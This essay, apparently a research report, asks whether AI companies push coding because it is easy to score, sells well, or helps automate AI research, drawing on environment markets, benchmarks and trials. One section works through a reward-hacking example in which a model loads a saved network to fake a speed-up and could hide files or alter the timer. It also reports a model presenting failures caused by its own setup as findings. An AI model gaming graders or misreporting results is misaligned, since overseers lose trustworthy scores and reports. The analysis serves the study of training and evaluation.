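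OpenAI's executives gave two reasons for the change of direction. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had given a commercial reason the week before, when she told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Sam Altman gave a different reason in his first interview after the closure, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He said that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies". He compared the decision to one OpenAI made around the time of GPT-3, when it shut down several projects that were going well, including robotics, because something more important was about to work.

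Both accounts may be true, since one model can write code for a bank and for OpenAI's own researchers. Where they differ, Simo's is probably the better guide to how OpenAI used the chips in the short run, because she was telling staff what to work on, while Altman was telling the public why he had closed a popular app. The Wall Street Journal's reporting also fits her account. According to Tangermann, in *Slopped Out*, the newspaper found that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and enterprise products based on its next model, codenamed Spud. Altman's phrase also covers "companies" as well as researchers, and OpenAI presumably hopes to sell automated companies.

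OpenAI also gave up less by closing Sora than the Disney figure suggests. Downloads of the app had fallen 45 percent by January, and no money had changed hands. Sora's research team kept working on simulating the physical world, now for robotics, so OpenAI didn't stop all its video research in favor of code. A company interested only in revenue would have had good reason to drop a fading video app, and so would a company interested only in automating research. Telling these motives apart would require knowing how OpenAI divided the freed chips among serving customers, training models and running agents for its own researchers.

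### Turning a research task into a training environment

Chips and engineers improve a model's coding only if the model has suitable tasks to practice on. A program or model scores each attempt at a task. Barber and Denain call this the grader in an Epoch AI newsletter, for which they gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. For an ordinary bug fix, the project's own tests can serve as the grader. Research engineering tasks can also be set up with a grader.

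Suppose a team has a script that trains a small language model in 600 seconds on one graphics chip, and an engineer could make it faster. The numbers are invented, but the steps are typical.

1. Someone packs the script, its training data and the exact versions of all its software into a container, a sealed copy of a working computer setup. Every attempt then starts from the same point.
2. The model gets an instruction: make the script faster without making the trained network worse. It may edit files and run commands for two hours.
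3. The designer writes correctness tests. The trained network must have the same size and layout as before, and its error on text held back from training must be no higher than the original's, say 3.30.
4. When the attempt is over, the grader runs the script three times and takes the middle running time.
5. If the script fails a test or is no faster than before, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is log₂(600 ÷ new running time). Each halving of the running time then earns one point, so 300 seconds scores 1 and 150 seconds scores 2.

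Suppose the model now makes eight attempts. Three break a test and two change nothing useful. One cuts the time to 400 seconds by loading data while the chip is busy with the previous batch. Another reaches 300 seconds by doing the arithmetic with fewer digits, and the last reaches 150 by combining both changes with a faster version of the slowest calculation. The average score is 0.45. Common training methods compare attempts at the same task, so they judge each attempt by how far its score is above or below that average.

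| Result of the attempt | Running time | Score | Score minus average | Score minus average if one failed attempt had cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a test | Any | 0 | −0.45 | −1.06 |
| No useful change | 600 s | 0 | −0.45 | −1.06 |
| Better data loading | 400 s | 0.58 | +0.14 | −0.48 |
| Fewer digits | 300 s | 1.00 | +0.55 | −0.06 |
| Combined changes | 150 s | 2.00 | +1.55 | +0.94 |
| Loads a saved network | 20 s | 4.91 | (absent) | +3.85 |

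Training makes the model much more likely to repeat the steps that led to the 150-second script, and less likely to repeat those that led to failures. If all eight attempts had failed, every score would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing. So several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted a model to succeed on a new task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A company might drop a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

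The last row of the table is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the designer wanted. During its two hours, the model runs the original script once and saves the trained network to a file. Its final script loads that file, trains the network for only a few seconds and stops. The network has the right size and its error is 3.30, so it passes both tests, and the grader records a thirtyfold speed-up.

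This rewards the cheat and also distorts what the model learns from the legitimate attempts. The average rises to 1.06, so the attempt that really doubled the speed now scores slightly below average, and training discourages it.

The designer can stop this by having the grader copy the script into a fresh container with no saved files. The model might then hide the network in another file the script is allowed to read, or alter the clock if the timer runs inside the container. Barber and Denain's interviewees called resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. They mentioned models that searched for a solution online, or looked up later versions of a project that already contained the bug fix.

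Scoring this kind of task takes a lot of chip time, whereas tests for a typical bug fix can finish in seconds. Three timed runs of up to ten minutes each take up to half an hour per attempt, or 32 hours for 64 attempts, not counting the model's own trial runs. These tasks also leave out research judgment, because somebody has already decided that the script is worth speeding up and what counts as success.

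Ordinary coding tasks are much easier to produce in bulk. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks. The pipeline starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public projects. Software keeps only the changes that developers accepted and that have a proper description and tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and the pipeline runs the tests before and after the change. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the change, all the failing tests pass after it, and the change doesn't break anything that worked.

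This left 21,336 tasks, a little under 5 percent of the original changes. Another method, SWE-smith, has a language model add bugs to working software, which gives a company more tasks from the same project. To train its V3.2 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code.

These numbers support the ease-of-learning explanation, because hardly any other profession leaves behind hundreds of thousands of finished jobs with a way to check each one. But a researcher at a smaller AI company told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some make much better engineering choices than others. Suppliers have also begun to build environments that include the chat, planning and code-editing tools programmers use. Building these takes more effort than downloading a project and running its tests.

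### What companies buy

More than 35 companies had started selling environments by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, and coding environments were in the highest demand. They believe buyers were acquiring defunct start-ups just to turn their private code into training tasks.

Most of the prices Barber and Denain give for a single task are between $200 and $2,000, though a complicated software engineering task occasionally costs $20,000. A copy of a website for an AI agent to practice on costs about $20,000, while a good replica of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Sellers charge four or five times as much for exclusive use of a task. Mechanize, one of the suppliers, estimates that a company then spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training, so a cheap, badly made task can waste more money on computing than it saves on the purchase.

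Anthropic appears to have been the most active buyer of environments, often as a new supplier's first customer. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by Wing VC, which as an investor in this market has no reason to guess low, estimated that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and that this amount was growing fast.

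Coding was central to Anthropic's purchases of training data, but the company was also buying more for computer use and biology. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spent more on training data overall than Anthropic did, across many more areas, and bought copies of hundreds of websites to train an agent to use a browser.

Google DeepMind's purchase of training environments best fits the research motive. Kourabi and Patel report that its researchers wanted coding and computer-use environments, "particularly ML related" ones. Few of Google's customers train their own models, so selling to them is a weak reason to buy machine-learning tasks. The evidence is one sentence in an analysts' report, without amounts, but it concerns research engineering directly, while most of the evidence on spending concerns coding in general.

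Other changes in demand fit the revenue explanation better. Barber and Denain found significant growth in demand for office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making spreadsheets. One founder expected this demand to "explode" in 2026 because AI companies care about what is valuable and what they can measure. Kourabi and Patel reported that spending on photography, music and design had also picked up, though training a language model requires none of these skills.

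Meanwhile, demand for mathematics tasks may have been shrinking, even though mathematical problems with known answers are about the easiest tasks to produce and score. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities. Ease of scoring helps to explain why companies started with mathematics and code, but it doesn't explain why code remained a priority when mathematics may not have.

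### What staff build for themselves

Companies probably do more training on AI research than their purchases suggest, because they build many of their own environments. Barber and Denain list three reasons to build in-house: the company avoids a supplier's profit margin, keeps its training priorities secret, and already has experts in certain fields, such as AI research. Its own staff can help with the slow training script, so it doesn't need an outside expert, as it would for a hospital task.

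AI tools make this cheaper still. One participant at CSET's July 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading AI company, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models. Toner and colleagues write that this was far more than he could have made by himself. If each environment had been worth as much as one ordinary purchased task, the batch would have cost between $200,000 and $2 million on the market. They may have been worth less, since a researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless environments that people produce by having AI write a buggy copy of a website. Toner and colleagues don't report what the thousand environments were about. But building environments is part of research engineering, so AI was already helping with some of that work.

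Toner and colleagues expect the staff's familiarity with AI research to shape models through "natural spillover". That familiarity could also steer training toward AI research even if the company never planned it. With the same budget, a company staffed by accountants might have built excellent bookkeeping agents first. Researchers also know what a model can and can't do, which helps them pick tasks of the right difficulty.

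This could account for some of the evidence that seems to support the research motive most strongly. At DeepMind, researchers on different teams chose which environments to buy, and machine-learning researchers will tend to choose machine-learning tasks whether or not anyone above them plans to automate research. Similarly, Meta's reassigned engineers wrote coding problems, as one would expect engineers to do.

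Habit is a weaker explanation when a company spends money to go beyond familiar work. AI companies can do this when they want to, since they hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through contractors to design tasks in fields their own staff don't know. A manager who tells engineers to build machine-learning tasks instead of product features is also making a deliberate choice, even if the engineers know such tasks well. Job postings and internal assignments would help distinguish habit from strategy if they showed whether someone had asked for research tasks or researchers had made them unprompted.

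### Tests that could double as training tasks

Companies also build research-engineering tasks to measure their models. Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code, for instance, closely resembles the invented example above. A company can use such a test as a warning that a model is getting close to doing research without people. It could also train the next model to score higher on the same test.

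Barber and Denain report that buyers use the same kinds of environment for reinforcement learning, for benchmarks, and to generate examples of good work for a model to imitate. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. The open-source company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments, including nanoGPT speedrunning, in which the aim is to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Programmers were already competing at this, so the contest needed little change to become a possible training task.

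A company that trained on its own risk test would make the test less reliable, because a higher score could then mean that the model had learned the test rather than become a better researcher. The company can guard against this by keeping the test private and training on different tasks. But if those tasks involved speeding up hundreds of other slow training scripts, the model would still learn much the same skill, and the company could truthfully say that the model had never seen the test. A published score on a research-engineering benchmark therefore shows that a company measures this ability, and perhaps that it worries about it, but not whether the company trained the model for it.

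### The missing breakdown

No AI company publishes its training effort by domain, so outsiders can't look up how much of the reinforcement learning behind Claude, Gemini or GPT went to ordinary software, to research engineering and to everything else. Toner and colleagues call the public information on automated AI research "patchy, voluntary" releases from companies. The available figures on training are mostly analysts' estimates of totals, such as Kourabi and Patel's guess that Google used less than 5 percent as much computing for the later stages of training Gemini 2.5 Pro as for pre-training.

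A complete list of purchases wouldn't fill this gap. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, far more than even the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments. A count of tasks wouldn't be enough either, because harder tasks need more attempts and some take far more computing to score. If each research task uses a hundred times as much computing as a bug fix, a company whose tasks are 99 percent bug fixes and 1 percent research still uses slightly more computing on research.

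## Differences in ability between companies and between research tasks

Without a breakdown of training effort, outsiders have to infer companies' priorities from what the finished models do well. Code is as easy for Google to train on as it is for Anthropic, so ease of training can't explain a large difference in coding ability between their models. Comparing research tasks tests whether the desire to automate AI research explains what models can do. A company with that goal wants to automate all of the research, but only some of the work is easy to score. If models do well on that part and badly on the rest, wanting to automate research isn't enough to make models good at all of it.

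### Why code is easy to learn

Wei states the ease-of-learning explanation as "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Fixing a bug in well-tested software meets nearly all of the five conditions he lists as making training easier, while choosing a research direction meets almost none.

| Wei's condition | Fixing a bug in tested software | Choosing a research direction |
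|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Mostly, since the tests pass or fail | Often not, even years later |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | Usually | No, it can take weeks of experiments |
| A computer can check many solutions at once | Yes, on cheap hardware | Only as many as there are spare AI chips |
| The score closely tracks quality | Fairly well, though clumsy code can pass | Poorly, since a bug can sink a good idea |
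| Solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed | Yes, for instance by running time | Only roughly |

Code is easy to check only when somebody has written good tests for it beforehand, which Wei compares to having the answer key for a mathematics competition. Without tests, he points out, following someone else's data-processing program closely enough to verify it can take as long as writing it. Programmers had already written tests to protect their own software, so AI companies started with a huge supply of them for free.

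Public code also helps at an earlier stage, because a model is trained on a great deal of it while learning to predict text. When reinforcement learning begins, the model can therefore already solve some coding tasks and learn from those successes. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described reinforcement learning against automatic scores as the major new stage of training in 2025, giving mathematics and code puzzles as examples. Models trained this way began breaking problems into intermediate steps, which looks like reasoning to people.

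Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to verify. His law also explains why models are so good at mathematics, though most programmers and businesses rarely need advanced mathematics.

His evidence is weaker than it looks. He argues that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would be unlikely to become popular. The list of solved benchmarks would therefore look much the same whether or not AI was making progress on harder-to-verify work.

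A bigger gap is that the law describes how easy a task is to train for, not whether anyone has done the training. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes a 2026 talk in which Karpathy made this point with chess. A computer could check a chess game instantly both when OpenAI made GPT-3.5 and when it made GPT-4, so ease of checking can't explain why GPT-4 played much better. Karpathy's explanation is that users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever the companies put into the training mix.

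### Google's lag and recovery

In early 2026 Google had the best general model by one common measure but was still behind at coding. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines scores from ten benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on the index, against 53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and led on six of the ten benchmarks. On Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, the same model placed seventh in coding, which fits the worry inside Google that spring about falling behind Anthropic.

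Ease of learning doesn't explain this, because Google had plenty of computing power, engineers and code to train on. Its seventh place on Arena could exaggerate the problem, since votes there measure which answer people like, which may not be the one that works. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which uses results from coding-agent tests, also says that Google "has historically underperformed in this area".

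OpenAI had a similar gap. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis in April, thought its coding model hadn't been world class on most measures since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and that OpenAI returned to the frontier with GPT-5.5. This is the judgment of a few analysts who use the tools. Unusual difficulty in training on code is an even less likely explanation for OpenAI's gap than for Google's.

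Google then caught up quickly, at least on one index. Gemini 4 Carbon, released to selected users in October, led the general index and came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives it 59 points as a coding agent, effectively a tie with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which have 58 each. Neon cost an average of $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

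Each model ran in its own company's coding tool, Neon in Google's Antigravity and the Claude models in Claude Code. The tool controls which files the model sees and how it runs commands, so a good tool can make up for a weaker model. The costs depend partly on prices that Google can set low. Neon was also third on the general index, so some of its coding gains may have come from a better model overall rather than from a special effort on code.

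The scores also come from work that is easy to check. The coding part of Artificial Analysis's general index, for example, consists of 132 changes to open-source software and 66 command-line tasks. The firm scores these largely with tests, though a language model also judges the software changes against a rubric. Google could have caught up on such tasks and still be behind on messier work.

Google's models seem to trail OpenAI's and Anthropic's on difficult tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the same generation of models on 206 such tasks in eleven fields, including software engineering, chip design and law. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3 percent, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4, Carbon with 10.9 and Neon with 10.1. Kan and colleagues call Gemini "decisively behind" in almost every field. Safety filters distort the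 overall scores by blocking some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, but they mostly lowered the scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they can't explain why Google's trailed. SemiAnalysis, which built the benchmark, had predicted Gemini's demise earlier in the year and admits that it was wrong.

Google's new coding team started work in April, seven months before Neon came out. The timing suggests that the company's attention mattered, although no published evidence shows that the team caused the improvement. The speed of the recovery suggests that ease of learning mattered too. Google went from an embarrassing weakness to a tie on a coding index in seven months, and this would probably have taken longer in a field without automatic tests.

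### The "Claudiness" of Claude

Epoch AI has looked for differences between developers in a much larger set of scores. It used principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding a few patterns in many measurements. The method weights the benchmarks so that the models' total weighted scores are spread as far apart as possible. It then finds a second set of weights whose totals are uncorrelated with the first totals and capture as much of the remaining variation as possible.

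Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after the release of Gemini 3, found that the first pattern explains about half the variation in benchmark scores. Its weights are all positive and similar in size, so it reflects general ability, meaning that a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. The second pattern looked to the article's writer like "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision" and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague's description was "it's Claude". Anthropic made the five models that score highest on this pattern, and OpenAI made the five that score lowest.

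The largest positive weights in this second pattern belong to benchmarks that test simulated office work, operating a desktop computer and building factories in a video game. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of bug fixing, does not have a large weight. "Claudiness" therefore has more to do with acting over many steps than with writing code. That ability is as useful in agents sold to offices as in agents that run a company's own experiments.

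The ease-of-learning explanation accounts less well for the negative weights, which are on questions about videos, a test of visual physics, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A computer can score all of these at least as easily as code, so if ease decided what models learn, Claude should have been as strong on them as its rivals. It was weaker, probably because Anthropic put less work into them, and Epoch thinks the company is making Claude this way on purpose.

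The second pattern was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with random data. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores using results from the most similar models, which could make one developer's models look more alike than they are. The data stop at about the time of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, long before Google's recovery.

Newer scores show similar differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch's overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. On software engineering, it trails Fable by 164 to 167, so which company leads depends on the task. Kan and colleagues likewise rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

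The size of these differences depends partly on how much companies can choose which abilities to improve. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and a developer can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at many things together only because customers want many things and companies pay for all of them. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. But in a completely deep world, a model's capability profile wouldn't be evidence of its developer's priorities, because the developer couldn't have produced a different profile.

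Claude's profile is weak evidence for the contingent world, but a separate Epoch AI study of 15 benchmarks provides evidence against it. The study found that models' rankings on benchmarks from different fields correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as their rankings on benchmarks from the same field (0.79). Epoch cautions that this partly reflects time, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost anything. Among models released in the same month, the correlation across fields could be much lower.

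Companies' choices do seem to affect what their models are good at, though much less than general progress does. But this doesn't show why a company made its choice. Anthropic's models stand out most at software engineering, and Anthropic has the most programmers among its customers, but it also wants to automate its own research. OpenAI has the most explicit public target for automated research, yet its models stand out in mathematics. If the research motive translated directly into coding ability, we would expect OpenAI's models to stand out most at coding. OpenAI could answer that research needs more than code, and Brin's plan for Google, as The Decoder describes it, also pairs a coding agent with AI that can handle mathematics and experiments. Still, the comparison between companies weakens the ease-of-learning explanation but doesn't clearly favor the research motive over revenue.

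### Making training code faster

Comparing tasks within AI research avoids this difficulty, because a company that wants to automate research wants good judgment at least as much as fast code.

Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, which it scores by running time, is near the easy end of the scale. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. It says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

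The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, as Anthropic explains in a footnote. Large training runs start from code that experts have already worked on for a long time, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is better evidence, because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is harder to interpret, because it shows what a researcher achieves in a working day, and a researcher with a month might find many of the same improvements.

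Even with these reservations, a model that was slightly worse than a person at a research engineering task became far better within a year. Both the ease-of-learning explanation and the research motive predict this, because the task is about as easy to score as research engineering gets and is also exactly what a company racing to automate research would want a model to do well. The result therefore doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

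### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it looked for a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction but later recovered. It then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

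Anthropic found 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher at 51 percent of them, and Mythos Preview did so at 64 percent in April 2026. With so few moments, chance could move each figure by about 8 points up or down. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, and almost any sensible alternative has a fair chance of beating a known mistake. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude now has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic itself says the comparison isn't like-for-like. To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time in those cases.

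The two results allow a rough estimate of how often a model would improve on a researcher over a whole project. Let *p* be the share of moments at which the researcher is about to go wrong. The model then has the better idea in a share of

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

of all moments. If researchers go wrong a quarter of the time, this comes to 31 percent. The model would have the better idea half the time only if researchers were going wrong at about 68 percent of moments, and a team that bad wouldn't be at a frontier company. The sum is crude, because the 20 percent figure isn't specific to Mythos Preview and many real moments are neither clear mistakes nor strong moves.

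The 20 percent result is evidence that the judge doesn't always prefer another AI's suggestion. But the judge saw only the outcome of the researcher's choice. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to predict its outcome and could have rated it too highly by missing problems that would have appeared in practice.

Still, the models improved on the same set of moments in five months, which is some evidence that companies can make progress on work they can't easily score. The method may also be useful for training, because a session's outcome can be used to grade the choices made during it, much as tests are used to grade code. A company that records all its researchers' sessions could collect thousands of these moments. However, Anthropic describes the exercise only as a measurement, and a model trained on such scores would learn to make choices that a judge with hindsight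 would rate highly, which may or may not be the same as learning to do good research.

Some open-ended tasks are easier to score. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of employees' most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. In one session, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible. Claude had to decide how to look for the cause, but it was easy to check whether the jobs had stopped crashing. Similarly, when Anthropic let Claude agents run an alignment project, the agents designed the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Models seem able to come up with their own methods, and even their own hypotheses, when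 they have a way to check whether they are getting closer.

### Who makes the decisions in practice

Planning was a small share of what OpenAI researchers' coding agents wrote, according to the company's records, but this adds little to the evidence that judgment lags. The share measures how much the agents wrote about planning, not how well they could plan. Deciding to drop one experiment and scale up another takes a sentence, while the code for an experiment can run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the output even if the agents made every decision. Researchers may also like choosing their own experiments and so never ask the agents to do it.

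Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts decisions instead. A language model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed them to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of those on how to do it. The users came from many professions, so the results aren't specific to AI research. They also show only who made the decisions, which depends on trust and habit as well as ability. But they suggest that the division between judgment and execution isn't unique to OpenAI or to its way of counting text.

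OpenAI's figures on success are more direct. Its agents generally became more successful between January and July at tasks of several lengths, but people still stepped in during over half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the agents had succeeded at 80 percent of those tasks, a hypothetical figure, they would have completed fewer than 40 percent without help. OpenAI doesn't distinguish small corrections from substantial help, so some of these successes may have needed only minor intervention.

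OpenAI's success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed much of the work that depends on research judgment, since it may take months to find out whether an idea was good. So the agents needed this much steering on the part of AI research that is easiest to check. They might need more on the rest, or researchers might not bother to give them that work at all.

### Epoch's trial on its own work

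Epoch tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. This is slow and expensive, but it covers tasks that automatic benchmarks usually leave out, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee, but that Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

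Models did better at clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, and worse at work that needed judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had written working code and collected real data, but it missed that its own setup had caused the failures, which a careful researcher would have suspected first.

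*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were about equal on Epoch's benchmark index. Differences between companies can therefore be larger on real work than on automatic tests, which is another reason not to give too much weight to Google's tie on the coding index.

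The models also rated their own output above better human work. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train research judgment with a language model as the grader, because a grader with this bias would reward the habits the training is meant to remove.

Epoch tests a modest number of tasks, and its staff study AI rather than build it. Its results also slightly understate progress by design, because its average leaves out tasks that AI can already do well enough. For example, Epoch began partly automating basic charts and removed that task from the trial once Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

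### Effort multiplied by ease

The following table sorts these tasks by whether a company needs them for AI research and whether they are easy to score.

| | Easy to score | Hard to score |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted for AI research | Speeding up a training script, finding out why jobs crash: models match or beat skilled people | Choosing the next experiment, noticing that a finding is a setup error: models are improving but unreliable |
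| Little use for AI research | Chess, questions about videos: models do well if their developer trained for it | Graphic design, business presentations: models are often weak, but improve quickly at some work that customers buy |

Most of the impressive results on AI research come from easily scored work, where all three explanations predict strength.

Research judgment is a more revealing case because companies that say they want to automate research must badly want models that have it, and theirs still don't reliably show it. A strong motive evidently can't make up for the lack of a good way to score research judgment. The models' unreliability doesn't show that the companies lack the motive, since they may have started with easier tasks, as Paleka advises.

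Ease of scoring isn't enough to make models good at a task either. Chess and video questions are very easy to score, but GPT-3.5 was poor at chess, and Claude was weak at understanding videos while it led at agentic work. Mathematics would be a less useful example because it has some value for AI research.

Hard-to-score work outside AI research is the natural comparison for research judgment. Nobody has measured progress in both on the same scale, but business presentations are improving fast. Artificial Analysis runs a test of office work that compares models' output in pairs, and Google's Carbon gained 293 points for presentation over its predecessor. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that lead means winning about 84 percent of comparisons. Pairwise comparison can score work that has no right answer, and Google had a commercial reason to work on presentations. So effort can improve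 hard-to-score work, and companies don't reserve that effort for research.

All this fits the idea that effort and ease multiply rather than add. If so, a model improves little at a task when either is near zero, even if the other is high, and very quickly when both are high, as they are for training code.

Suppose that a given amount of training compute improves a model's bug fixing by ten units or its research judgment by one. Even a company that valued a unit of judgment five times as much as a unit of bug fixing would use the compute for bug fixing, because the gain would be worth ten instead of five. An outsider might conclude that the company cared little about research. A company that only wanted to sell coding tools would make the same choice, so a focus on code is weak evidence of any particular motive.

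The multiplication is only approximate. A model usually improves somewhat at things nobody trained it for, as the correlation across fields suggests. Companies can also make a task easier to score by writing tests, hiring experts or building a judge with hindsight, so ease depends partly on what companies want. In the example, a company that could get three units of judgment for the same computing would switch to judgment at once, because it would gain fifteen units of value.

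### Whether judgment is next in line

The example also shows why weak judgment may be temporary. As a model nears the limit of bug fixing, further training on it brings smaller gains, so the same company would eventually shift computing power to training judgment, even with the same goals. According to Dubach, Karpathy thinks that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order. Anthropic suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles, which AI used to do badly.

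Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's models improved on the next-step test, and Epoch has handed AI a task that it recently couldn't do. In an earlier trial, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task, but he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

The comparison with jokes is less convincing. People can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke is right, and they had written down many such explanations before anyone trained a model. It may take months to find out whether a research direction is good, and failed ones often go unrecorded. By Wei's conditions, explaining jokes would be much closer to coding than to research taste. AI's success with jokes is therefore weak evidence of how long research judgment will take, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that judgment at all.

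If models' research judgment will improve as their coding did, only later, they should start to win more than 20 percent of the time when the researcher's own choice was strong, and agents should need less help with tasks of a given length. Without such predictions the claim can't be tested, because any failure can count as "not yet". If neither measure improves while coding scores keep rising, a delay alone does not explain the gap between judgment and coding. Another rise in the win rate on the 129 moments when the researcher went wrong would be weaker evidence, because avoiding somebody else's mistake is easier than improving on a good idea.

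## Usage records, staff surveys and outside audits of research speed

It isn't obvious how much AI should speed up research if it is good at research engineering but unreliable at research judgment. An agent that writes an experiment in an hour doesn't give its user more good ideas or more chips to test them on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures from their research teams. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to find out how much AI speeds up research.

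The figures disagree widely, largely because they measure different things. Suppose a researcher used to add 200 lines of code a day and now adds 1,600. Her code volume has risen eightfold. Her task speed, meaning how quickly she finishes a given job, may only have doubled, because much of the new code is for charts and tools she wouldn't have bothered with before. Her research output, meaning finished experiments with usable results, may have grown by half, since she still has to wait for chips to run each experiment. Model progress depends on how many of those results improve the next model, and it may have increased even less.

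### METR's trials with developers

The cleanest evidence is about task speed. The earliest comes from a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

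The slowdown result is now dated. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor, well before agents could work alone for hours, and they knew their projects so well that an AI could tell them little. Their misjudgment is more relevant today. Even though they had just done the work, their estimates of AI's effect were off by almost 40 percentage points.

METR started a second experiment later in 2025, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data as part of an effort to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. This time, ten of the original programmers took about 18 percent less time with AI, and a larger group of new recruits took about 4 percent less. Neither result was statistically clear, because the plausible range for each included a small slowdown.

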